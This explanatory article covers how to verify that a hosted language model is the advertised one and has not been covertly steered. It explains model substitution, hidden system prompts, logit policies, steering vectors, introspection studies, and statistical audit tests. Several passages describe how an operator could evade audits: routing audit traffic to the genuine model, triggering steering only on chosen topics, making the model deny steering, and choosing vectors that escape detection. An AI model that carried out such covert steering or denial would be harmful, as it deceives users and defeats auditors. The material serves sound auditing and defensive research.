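# How to check that a hosted language model is the one advertised and has not been covertly steered

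## What lies between a published model and the answer a user reads

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a vast amount of writing, which produces a file of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate what is likely to come next in any passage. Few people run a model themselves. They type into a chat window or use software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the calculation happens on someone else's machines. The user picks a model by name, often pays for it, and gets text back.

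The text of an answer doesn't establish where it came from. An operator can serve a cheaper or altered model under the advertised name, which is called model substitution. An operator can also run the right model and secretly add something that tilts its answers toward a product, a party or a viewpoint, which is called covert steering. Users and auditors can check for both, but what each check can show depends on how the hosted model is put together. Camargo (2026) argues in *The Invisible Editorial Layer* that auditors should examine the whole deployed system: the weights, the operator's hidden instructions, any text the system looks up, any adjustment made while the model runs, and the settings that control how it chooses words. The argument is about what is technically possible, and Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its model.

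### One question, from message to answer

A user's request first reaches a router, software that passes it to one of many machines. The operator controls the router and the user can't see it, so the operator can change which model answers without the user knowing. Some changes are deliberate policy. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Cyber Safety*, the company sent requests for its GPT-5.3-Codex model to the less capable GPT-5.2 when automatic monitors flagged them as risky. The request logs named the model that answered, but at the time of writing only a test version of one client displayed a notice. Requests can also be misrouted by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the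 worst hour, after a routine change to load balancing. Users whose requests reached a wrong server tended to be sent there again, while others noticed nothing.

Next, the operator puts its own text, called the system prompt, in front of the question. Users do not usually see it. A single line asking the model to mention one vendor first could determine what the shop owner reads. Even an innocent line can have effects that its writers miss. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding assistant, Claude Code, to keep final answers under about 100 words. The company had seen no harm in weeks of internal testing, but it removed the line after broader tests found a 3% drop on one evaluation, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

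The assistant may also search the web or a database and paste what it finds into the same block of text. Outsiders write those pages, but the operator decides which collection to search and how to rank the results. The shop owner may get links to two reviews and never learn about a third that was ranked too low to appear.

The software then splits everything into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and runs them through the weights in a calculation called a forward pass. The operator decides which file of weights to load. It could hold a smaller model, the advertised model after extra training, or a quantized copy, which stores each number at lower precision to save memory and money. The operator can also add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the intermediate results of the pass to push the output toward a topic or attitude. Steering does not change the weights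 file on disk.

Out of the forward pass comes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the only possible tokens are the names of vendors A, B and C, with logits of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1, their chances are roughly 51%, 31% and 19%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises A's chance to about 67% and reduces C's to 9%. If the temperature stays at 1 but C's logit is increased by 1, C's chance doubles to 38%, equal to A's, even though the model's input contains no instruction to prefer C.

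Some services report the log probability of each token along with the text. This is the logarithm of the token's probability at a temperature of 1, so it is about −0.68 for vendor A in the example and close to zero for a nearly certain token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these values carry far more information than the text alone. In addition to the token chosen, they show which other tokens were possible and how their probabilities compared.

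The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. The operator sets the temperature, a cutoff that discards unlikely tokens, and perhaps a penalty on words that have already appeared. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of hosted models from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers vary all of these settings and usually document none of them. Users may not be able to choose the settings themselves. OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that the model ignores any temperature or cutoff a customer sends. One of the 2025 faults at Anthropic also occurred at this stage. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so a few people who wrote in English found Thai words in the reply.

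Finally, a filter may inspect the text before the user sees it, or monitor the account behind the request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that suspicious activity on its specialised cybersecurity models can lead to a temporary limit on access. Such filters have good uses, but one that can remove instructions for an attack could also remove a sentence critical of one vendor, and the shop owner would see only the remaining text.

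If an answer recommends vendor A, the preference could come from training, the system prompt, a review the system looked up, or a nudge to the logits. Camargo gives a short proof that answers alone cannot show which. For any model and any pattern of answers within its range, some adjustment of the logits makes the model produce exactly that pattern, and a different model could produce the same pattern with no adjustment. The proof assumes an operator who can calculate the perfect adjustment, which is hard in practice, and Camargo accepts that log probabilities or a copy of the weights can narrow the possibilities a lot. With only the text, though, a test can show that answers favor vendor A but not why.

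### Identity, integrity and neutrality

The shop owner might want assurance on three points that are easy to confuse. Identity means that the answer came from the advertised model. Integrity means that nobody added anything undeclared around that model. Neutrality means that the system, as declared, does not improperly favour anyone.

A service can run the advertised model and still alter its answers through the software around it. In March 2026, an efficiency change to Claude Code introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of certain sessions. Users complained that the assistant was forgetful and repetitive. They were getting the model they had chosen, and according to Anthropic the API was unaffected. The fault was in the layer around the model, and it went undisclosed because no one had noticed it. A secret instruction to promote vendor A would be the same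 kind of failure, but deliberate.

A service can run the advertised model with no hidden instructions and still not be neutral. A developer could train a model that prefers vendor A, publish its weights and full system prompt, and serve exactly that. The model would pass a perfect identity check despite its bias. Neutrality is also the hardest of the claims to define, since an unbiased model may often recommend vendor A simply because it suits small shops. Somebody has to decide what counts as improper before anyone can measure neutrality.

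A host can also run a different model from the one it advertises without slanting the answers. If it swaps a large model for a smaller one from the same family to save money, it has cheated the shop owner, who may still receive a fair, though less expert, comparison of accounting packages. Finding a substitution is therefore not evidence of political or commercial slant, nor does finding no slant suggest that the right model is running.

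### Developers, hosts and resellers

Which of these claims is most in doubt depends on who runs the service. Many well-known assistants are run by their developers, who keep the weights closed, so outsiders can't download them. A developer has little reason to pass off another model as its own. But it could favour a product in exchange for advertising income, or lean toward a political position out of conviction or under pressure. It can also lose control of its own system. On three occasions in 2025, users of the platform X received answers from xAI's Grok model with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Users of a closed model typically get little besides text. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant quotes an error message that log probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models,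 and reports that GPT-5.1 still returns some.

Hosts rent out computing power to run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They often compete to serve the same model at the lowest price, which gives them a reason to substitute something cheaper to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a host that advertises a model with 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) but serves one with 70 billion, or a heavily quantized copy. A host might also divert requests to another version when its machines are busy, without intending fraud. According to *API-TAIL*, replacing only a small fraction of answers is the harder case for an auditor, because it saves money while leaving most responses untouched. Users have the advantage that they can download the weights and use their copy as a reference model, a trusted standard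 for comparison. Some hosts also supply log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter did so, where an endpoint is one provider's offer of one model.

Resellers sell access to models that they don't own and may never run themselves. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what it calls shadow APIs, services that offer closed models through an undocumented route, on the reseller's own credentials, in places where the developer does not sell. Buyers use them because official access is expensive, hard to pay for, or unavailable in their country. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had shut down by the time of writing. A reseller can profit by substituting a cheaper model for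 the one advertised, and 11 of the 24 endpoints tested failed an identity check. Buyers have the least access of anyone trying to check a model, because they usually see only its text, have no weights to compare it with, and depend on a seller who may be gone next month. The study excluded authorised cloud platforms and gateways that disclose where they send requests.

An auditor may have text only, text with log probabilities, a downloadable copy of the weights, or the provider's active help, and often some combination. Text is always available but easy to misread. Cai and colleagues tried the obvious test of asking models their names. The models gave at best a family name and a developer. Questions about their size or numerical precision got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA made them give the correct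 family name far less often.

Much stronger checks are possible if the provider helps. The provider can send a compressed record of the model's internal calculation, so that someone with the weights can replay it. It can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the hardware that its own staff are not supposed to read or alter, and the hardware can then report to a distant user which software it loaded (remote attestation). Or it can compute a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. But a provider can decline to do any of this, and can also restrict ordinary access. Cai and colleagues report that several major providers removed or restricted a setting for adjusting logits after researchers showed that it could expose a model's full scores.

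### What a test or a signature establishes

Most checks on answers are statistical. The auditor starts from the null hypothesis that the provider is honest and its answers follow the same pattern as the advertised model's. The test measures how surprising the collected answers would be if that were true. A false positive occurs when the test flags an honest provider. An auditor who accepts a 5% chance of that and tests 26 honest services should expect one or two false positives. A test can also miss a real difference, and its statistical power is the chance that it detects one. The false positive rate has to be judged together with power, because a test that never flags any provider has no false positives but also no power.

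Even a real difference between a hosted model and the auditor's own copy can have an innocent explanation. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages, because other users' requests and differences between machines affect the arithmetic. Honest hosts also choose settings they don't document, which can cause further differences. *API-TAIL* therefore tests against a range of legitimate configurations, which is fairer to hosts but makes it easier for a dishonest one to escape detection.

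The checks that rely on a provider's help use two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file of any size. Changing one digit of the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that matches it. A provider that publishes the hash of its weights or system prompt commits to those contents, because it cannot later swap them and claim the new ones were there all along. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can verify with the matching public key. It ties a statement to its signer and exposes later changes. Camargo proposes combining the two in a signed, dated record with hashes of the weights, runtime policies, sampling settings and serving code.

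Neither tool guarantees that a statement is true. A host can publish and sign the correct hash of a model but run something else, so the signature needs to come from hardware that measured what it loaded. A policy can also favour vendor A even when the record of it is genuine.

| Claim | What it means for the shop owner | Kinds of check that can bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The named model wrote this answer | Comparison with a reference model, using answers or log probabilities; behavioural fingerprints (patterns in answers that identify a model); replay of the calculation; remote attestation; zero-knowledge proof; running authentic weights oneself |
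| Integrity | Nobody added an undeclared prompt, filter or adjustment | Comparison with a reference model under the declared settings; attestation or proof that covers the prompt, policies and code as well as the weights; running the whole system oneself |
| Neutrality | The declared system favours no vendor improperly | Matched questions with the brand or party names swapped; repeated questions in varied wording; searches for hidden objectives in the weights; human review of the declared prompt and policies |

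## How an operator can steer a model while it runs

Suppose an operator wants its assistant to recommend vendor A whenever a shop owner asks which accounting package to buy. The operator can do this without retraining the model, by putting an instruction in the prompt, changing the scores the software uses to choose each word, or adding to the values the model computes internally as it runs. None of these methods alters the weights file, so checking only that file would not reveal them.

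### Instructions the user doesn't see

The easiest method is to add a line to the system prompt, such as one telling the assistant to call vendor A the safe choice. The probability of every token depends on all the text before it, so that line can influence the whole answer. Adding it takes no special skill, and the operator can reword it at any time.

An instruction is also the easiest kind of steering to discover. Camargo points out that a hidden prompt is text in the model's input, so a user may be able to get the model to repeat it, or someone may leak it. The same is true of slanted documents in a database the assistant searches. Changes to the scores or to the model's internal numbers leave no text to extract.

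### A push on the scores

A logit policy is a rule that changes the model's logits before the software draws a token:

$$z' = z + \lambda s$$

Here $z$ is the model's own logit for a token, $s$ is a score the operator assigns to it, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the policy applies. A positive $s$ makes a token more likely, and a negative $s$ makes it less likely. The operator can recalculate $s$ at every step, using the conversation so far and anything it knows about the user.

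Suppose a model is about to name a vendor, with probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C. The operator adds 0.69 to A's logit, which multiplies A's odds by $e^{0.69}$, or about 2. The odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43, to about 0.86, which corresponds to a probability of 0.86/1.86, or about 0.46. B falls to 0.31 and C to 0.23. A is now the most likely recommendation, but more than half of the answers still name B or C. A shop owner who asked once and was told B would have no reason to suspect steering.

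The same push has much less effect where the model already has a clear preference. For example, a vendor's probability of 0.01 would rise only to about 0.02. A practical policy would also need a way to recognise the topic, perhaps a classifier, because brand names often span several tokens and those tokens can appear in unrelated text.

Services already change logits in a similar way to watermark text, although watermarks don't favour a company or a party. Some watermarking systems use a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into preferred and other tokens, then slightly favour the preferred ones so that software can later recognise the text as machine-written. Camargo cites SynthID-Text, a watermarking system designed for large-scale use, as evidence that serving software can systematically change token probabilities while the writing stays good.

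Camargo uses the name "probability placement" for undisclosed commercial influence on the token probabilities of what looks like an ordinary assistant. Economists and computer scientists had earlier proposed token auctions, in which advertisers bid for influence over text that everyone involved treats as advertising. With probability placement, the user takes the result for the assistant's own judgment. Without saying anything false, the assistant could be made to name vendor A more often or earlier, attach words such as "reliable" to A, or mention B's drawbacks while leaving out the same drawbacks in A.

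The operator could also vary $\lambda$ from person to person, using stronger steering for people whose profiles suggest they are open to persuasion. An auditor with a new account might then see a weaker slant than the customers the operator is targeting. Camargo presents all of this only as technically feasible.

### A direction added inside the model

A steering vector acts earlier, during the forward pass. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and between layers it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. Many traits of the output correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers, and a common way to find one is to compare examples. The operator runs the model on texts that show a trait and on matching texts that don't, averages the activations in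 each group, and subtracts:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

Then, while the model answers real questions, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the activation $h$ at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

If each activation had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for texts that praise vendor A and (1, 1) for neutral texts. The vector is the difference, (2, 0). With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the software adds 1 to the first number and leaves the second unchanged. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the trait.

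The best-known public demonstration of steering ran for 24 hours in 2024. Anthropic had found a combination of neurons in its Claude 3 Sonnet model that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or processed a picture of it. The company strengthened that combination and let anyone talk to the modified model. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model suggested spending $10 on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Anthropic added no system prompt and did no further training. It found the direction corresponding to that combination with dictionary learning, which extracts many directions without labelled examples, but it still steered the model by adding to the activations.

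Golden Gate Claude was designed to be conspicuous. A covert operator would want to change an assistant's recommendations without making it visibly strange. Later that year, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet along 29 directions related to social bias and politics (*Evaluating feature steering*, 2024). The model's scores on general knowledge hardly changed within a moderate range of steering strengths, but dropped sharply beyond it. Moderate steering was still enough to change political answers substantially. Turning up a direction associated with opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion choices by 50%. It also increased anti-immigration choices by about 22%, a larger effect than the researchers got from a direction that was about immigration.

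More recent measurements on open-weight models show a smaller and less consistent effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters toward or away from seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each case, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested it on new questions. Across 109 settings, steering moved the probability of the targeted answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction on two-choice questions. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect, so the change came from the particular direction rather than from disturbing the model in general.

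Results vary widely around this average. When models wrote freely instead of choosing between two answers, steering still made them more or less sycophantic as intended, but steering toward hallucination (making things up) and steering away from it both increased it. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) predicted which traits respond by comparing the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread inside each group. Over six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the strength of steering, where 1 would be perfect. An operator could therefore estimate in advance whether a preference will be easy to induce. However, the datasets covered personas, truthfulness and safety, so they don't show how easily an operator could make a model prefer one accounting package.

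An auditor might be able to recognise steering by the damage it does. Raj's settings worsened performance outside the benchmarks that the method protected. With losses on those benchmarks limited to 3 percentage points, scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

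Steering often has side effects on style too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models along dozens of directions and had another model rate the answers for 67 behaviours. Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. Most of the variation followed a single pattern of answers becoming either more elaborate or terser.

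These side effects give someone outside the service only weak evidence of steering. Ong and colleagues measured the change over the widest range of strengths that still produced coherent text, and the typical side effect was only 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. A gentler push would presumably have a smaller effect. The method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) calculates the least disruptive change that still achieves a chosen amount of steering. An operator could also switch the vector on only when accounting software comes up, so tests on other subjects would not detect it. Terse answers also have many innocent causes, such as Anthropic's instruction to keep Claude Code's answers short.

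Steering vectors don't seem to outperform plain instructions. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open-weight model, found that even a refined version of steering worked less well than a simple request in the system prompt. In a preliminary comparison in 2024, Anthropic found that prompts and steering were about equally good at changing political answers without affecting others. An operator who only wanted results would probably use a prompt. Vectors and logit policies are attractive because they involve no hidden text that could leak.

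### Why answers can't show where a bias comes from

An auditor who finds that the assistant favours vendor A will want to know what is responsible. Camargo's proof that answers alone can't settle this takes only a few lines. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the base model gives to token $w$ after some piece of text, and let $Q(w)$ be whatever probability the operator would like it to have. The only condition is that $Q$ can't use a token to which the base model gives no chance at all. This rules out very little, because the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities never produces an exact zero. The operator then chooses the adjustment

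$$\lambda s(w) = \log \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$$

Adding this to a token's logit multiplies its probability by $Q(w)/P(w)$, which gives

$$P(w) \cdot \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w)$$

The new values already add up to 1, so users get exactly the probabilities $Q$. Suppose the base model recommends A, B and C with probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. To swap the probabilities of A and C, the operator adds 0.92 to A's logit, subtracts 0.92 from C's and leaves B's unchanged. Suppose another company trains a model that recommends A, B and C with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and serves it with no adjustment. The two services give the same answers at the same rates, so asking more questions doesn't help to tell them apart.

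The argument extends from single tokens to whole answers if the operator repeats the adjustment at each step, but the operator must then know the desired probabilities after every possible piece of text. That is nearly as demanding as having the second model. The proof therefore shows that a matching policy exists, but not that an operator could easily build it or that a crude push toward one brand would look like natural training. Camargo expects prompts, retrieved text and steering vectors to produce similar overlaps, although the proof covers only logit policies. Timing measurements may also help expose a runtime policy.

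An auditor can still detect a bias despite this result. If the auditor knows that the advertised model recommends A 30% of the time and the service does so 46% of the time, about 70 answers give an 80% chance of noticing the difference, using a test with a 5% false positive rate. The auditor needs a trusted source for the 30%, and the next section explains how to get one by running a copy of an open-weight model. A confirmed difference wouldn't identify the cause. The operator can also change its policy from week to week, so a finding of bias applies only to the service and date tested.

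Moving to another host that runs the same open model will help the shop owner if the current host added the preference for vendor A, but not if the preference comes from the model's weights. A provider could help to show which is the case by publishing a signed record of its runtime configuration, which a later section covers.

### Asking the model whether someone is steering it

A model can read a hidden prompt because the prompt is part of its input. A steering vector isn't text, so a truthful report of steering would have to come from the model's activations.

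Anthropic tested its Claude models for this ability in experiments first published in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told each model that researchers might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, noticed the injection and identified the word in about 20% of these trials at the most favourable layer and strength. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

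The failures matter more to someone worried about covert steering. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones produced garbled text. In one case, a model injected with the vector for "ocean" answered that it detected nothing, then added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The wording of the question also made a large difference. When Lindsey left out the explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers under injection suggested any awareness of it.

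Training can make models much more reliable at detecting injected vectors. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to report injected vectors, using 500 concepts, and tested them on 121 concepts not used in training. The models detected 0% to 8% of injections before training and 43.3% to 95.5% afterwards, with no false alarms on clean test inputs. However, the trained models mostly recognised vectors that pointed in similar directions to those used in training. When the researchers built vectors for the same purpose with a different statistical method, detection in one model fell to about 1%. An operator who knew about the training could choose a vector that evades detection.

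Detecting the steering also didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried to steer five of the models toward wrong answers on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. After the training, steering succeeded more often in all five, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This was partly because the untrained models often produced nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones remained fluent and gave the wrong answer. In its full form, the training also lowered one model's score on school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%.

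Some models seem to register steering internally without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally answered that nothing had happened, but its middle layers carried a clear signal of the injection, which faded in the final layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing an internal direction associated with refusing requests from Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B raised its detection of steering from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%.

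People who hold the weights can apply these findings by reading the middle layers, editing the model or training it to report injections. They can also run it with and without a known vector and count how often it answers correctly. Before handing a model to an outside host, for example, a developer could train it to report steering, though a determined host might still find a vector the model doesn't detect.

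A user can learn very little about this steering by questioning a hosted model, because the reply comes from the system under suspicion. An operator willing to promote a vendor in secret could also instruct the model to deny it, or raise the logit of the word "no". A policy that changes logits is especially hard for the model to report, because it acts after the forward pass has produced them. It affects the model's later calculations only through the text already written.

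A user can sometimes see a steered model correct itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models away from the subject of a question and found that Llama 3.3 70B openly interrupted and corrected itself in 3.8% of cases. But if a model is steered to recommend vendor A when asked about vendors, its answer is still on the subject, so it may not correct itself.

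A user could still improve the question by first pasting in a document that argues AI introspection is possible. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% by giving the model such a document, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even so, a "yes" would not identify the cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found that two open-weight models could tell steered activations from no intervention better than chance, but could not reliably distinguish steering from altered input text. The researchers suggest that the models may be responding to anything irregular. Without a clean copy to question in the same way, the user also cannot know how often the model answers "yes" when nobody is steering it.

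## Testing a hosted open-weight model against your own copy

An auditor with a copy of an open-weight model can put the same questions to the copy and to the hosted service, and compare the answers. Single answers will differ even when the host is honest, because both systems pick words at random, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, formulated the problem in the way that later work follows. The auditor collects a set of answers from each system, then tests the null hypothesis that both sets come from the same distribution.

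### Setting up the comparison

The auditor first sets up a reference model with the configuration the host claims to run, including the exact model release, numerical precision, system prompt, temperature, any cutoff on unlikely tokens and the maximum answer length. Small models need little hardware. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran reference models of up to 11 billion parameters on a single workstation graphics card. Most people can't run Llama 3.1 405B, which is why they depend on hosts. An auditor without a copy can use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference, but this only shows whether the service has changed since then.

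The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a host that recognises an audit can send the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

The choice of prompts also determines what an audit can find. *Trust from afar*, a study of altered copies of GPT-2, a small and old model, reports that the prompts mattered more for detection than the kind of alteration. One copy had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular input triggers. It passed every ordinary set of prompts, but a single query of another kind exposed it. If the shop owner suspects that the model favours vendor A, the audit needs to include questions about accounting software.

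One audit covers a short period, so the auditor has to repeat it, and each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. With a separate test every week and a 5% false positive rate, an honest host would fail two or three times a year on average, and would have a 93% chance of failing at least once. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per test reduces that yearly chance to about 5%, but makes each test less likely to catch a dishonest host. The auditor can also rerun a failed test on fresh prompts before accusing the host.

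### Simpler comparisons and why they fail

An honest host could easily fail a test that requires its text to match the auditor's word for word, even if the auditor sets the temperature to zero so that both systems always choose the most likely token (greedy decoding). The host's hardware and software may round numbers slightly differently from the auditor's. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to change the choice, and then everything after it can differ too.

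A dishonest host could also pass, because a test with greedy decoding compares only each system's top choice, as Gao and colleagues point out. In an earlier example, the model named vendors A, B and C with probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. Adding 0.2 to A's logit would raise A's probability to 0.34, but greedy decoding would still pick B.

Benchmark scores have a similar weakness. Two models can get the same share of questions right and still write differently, and a host may recognise well-known test questions. A total score also can't expose a host that uses a different model for only some answers. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection and also reject text classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise a model by its style. Classifiers need a very large number of queries, and they failed to identify quantized copies when Cai and colleagues evaluated them. Asking the model its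 name is no better, for the reasons given earlier.

In the final version of their paper, Cai and colleagues are pessimistic about all methods that rely on software alone. They conclude that tests on text need many queries and miss subtle substitutions, and that methods based on log probabilities fail because of the normal variation between runs. Chauvin and colleagues got around some of that variation by repeatedly requesting a single token of output, averaging its log probabilities, and tracking the averages over time. This could detect one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

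The two results are compatible. Averaging removes random noise, so it works well for comparing an endpoint with its own past. But that comparison would not reveal an endpoint that had served the wrong model from the first day, because its averages would be steady. Comparing a host's averages with a private copy's is harder, because a difference in hardware or software could shift them in a consistent direction, which averaging does not remove.

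### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao and colleagues test for equality with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. The auditor first needs a rule for how similar two answers are. Theirs is to count the positions at which both answers have the same token. If each word is one token, "Vendor A is cheapest" and "Vendor B is cheapest" match at three of the four positions. Applying the rule to every pair of answers to the same prompt gives three averages, which the MMD combines:

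$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{ref, ref}} + \bar{k}_{\text{host, host}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{ref, host}}$$

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two hosted answers at 13, and a reference answer and a hosted one at 11. The MMD is 12 + 13 − 2 × 11 = 3. If both systems had the same distribution, the three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To find out whether an MMD of 3 is large, the auditor mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the MMD. The auditor repeats this several hundred times to see what values arise when the sets differ only by chance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values reach 3, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the systems are the same.

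Gao and colleagues measured the power of this test by asking models to continue short passages from Wikipedia in five languages. They collected ten continuations of each of 25 prompts from both systems and cut each continuation at 50 tokens. The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies. It was much weaker at distinguishing a model stored with 16 bits per number from one stored with 32.

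Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after a single pass through the data, the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when they trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia passages, so an auditor may notice fine-tuning without knowing its subject. When they replaced one model with another, the test reliably distinguished every pair they tried except some within the Llama family. For example, it told the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 apart 75% of the time.

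An audit in the summer of 2024 applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies and serving four Llama models. It flagged 11 endpoints as different from Meta's published weights, and testing each endpoint cost less than $1. If the false positive rate was 5%, as in the simulations, chance would explain only one or two of the 11, so most of the differences were probably real. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been. A difference could come from badly configured software as well as from a deliberate swap, and the audit is too old to guide anyone choosing a host now.

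### Ranking each hosted answer among the copy's own

The MMD test sends each prompt to the host several times, and a host might notice the repetition. Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test to need only one hosted answer per prompt, while the auditor's machine does the extra computation. Their audits use 100 prompts and, for each prompt, collect one answer from the host and 100 from the reference model.

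The auditor scores each answer by running it through the reference model and, at each position, ranking the whole vocabulary from the most likely token to the least likely. The score is the average natural logarithm of the ranks of the answer's tokens. An answer whose four tokens rank 1st, 1st, 3rd and 2nd scores (0 + 0 + 1.10 + 0.69)/4, or about 0.45. A high score means that the reference model would be unlikely to choose that wording. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores and chose this one because it best separated original models from altered ones.

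The auditor then finds where the hosted answer's score falls among the $m$ reference scores for the same prompt:

$$r = \frac{b + cU}{m}$$

Here $b$ is the number of reference scores below the hosted one, and $c$ is the number tied with it. $U$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that splits the ties fairly. If the hosted score is higher than 84 of 100 reference scores and ties with two, and $U$ is 0.5, the rank is 0.85.

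If the host runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, so the rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Across many prompts the ranks should therefore spread out evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from even spacing. Let $r_1$ to $r_n$ be the ranks sorted from smallest to largest, and let $g_k = (k - 0.5)/n$ be the place where even spacing would put number $k$. The statistic is

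$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (r_k - g_k)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Suppose five prompts give ranks of 0.78, 0.85, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.97. Even spacing would put them at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The squared gaps are 0.462, 0.303, 0.144, 0.044 and 0.005, which add up to 0.958. Adding 1/60 gives a statistic of about 0.98. With five prompts, an honest host would average about 0.17 and exceed roughly 0.45 only 5% of the time, so this host fails. The chance that all five ranks of an honest host are 0.78 or higher is also small, at $0.22^5$, or about 1 in 1,900. The host's wording was consistently unusual for the reference model, which could be due to a different model or just a higher temperature.

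Zhu and colleagues measured power while varying the share of requests sent to an altered model from none to all, then averaged the results. Even an excellent test scores below 1, because the average includes cases with little or no substitution. A test that raised an alarm 5% of the time, regardless of the answers, would score 0.05. Both tests in the comparison used 100 requests to the host.

| What the host changed | Rank-based test | MMD test |
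|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, quantized to 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| The same three models, quantized to 8 bits | 0.049 to 0.132 | 0.043 to 0.158 |
| Hidden system prompt that disables safety rules (Mistral and Gemma) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

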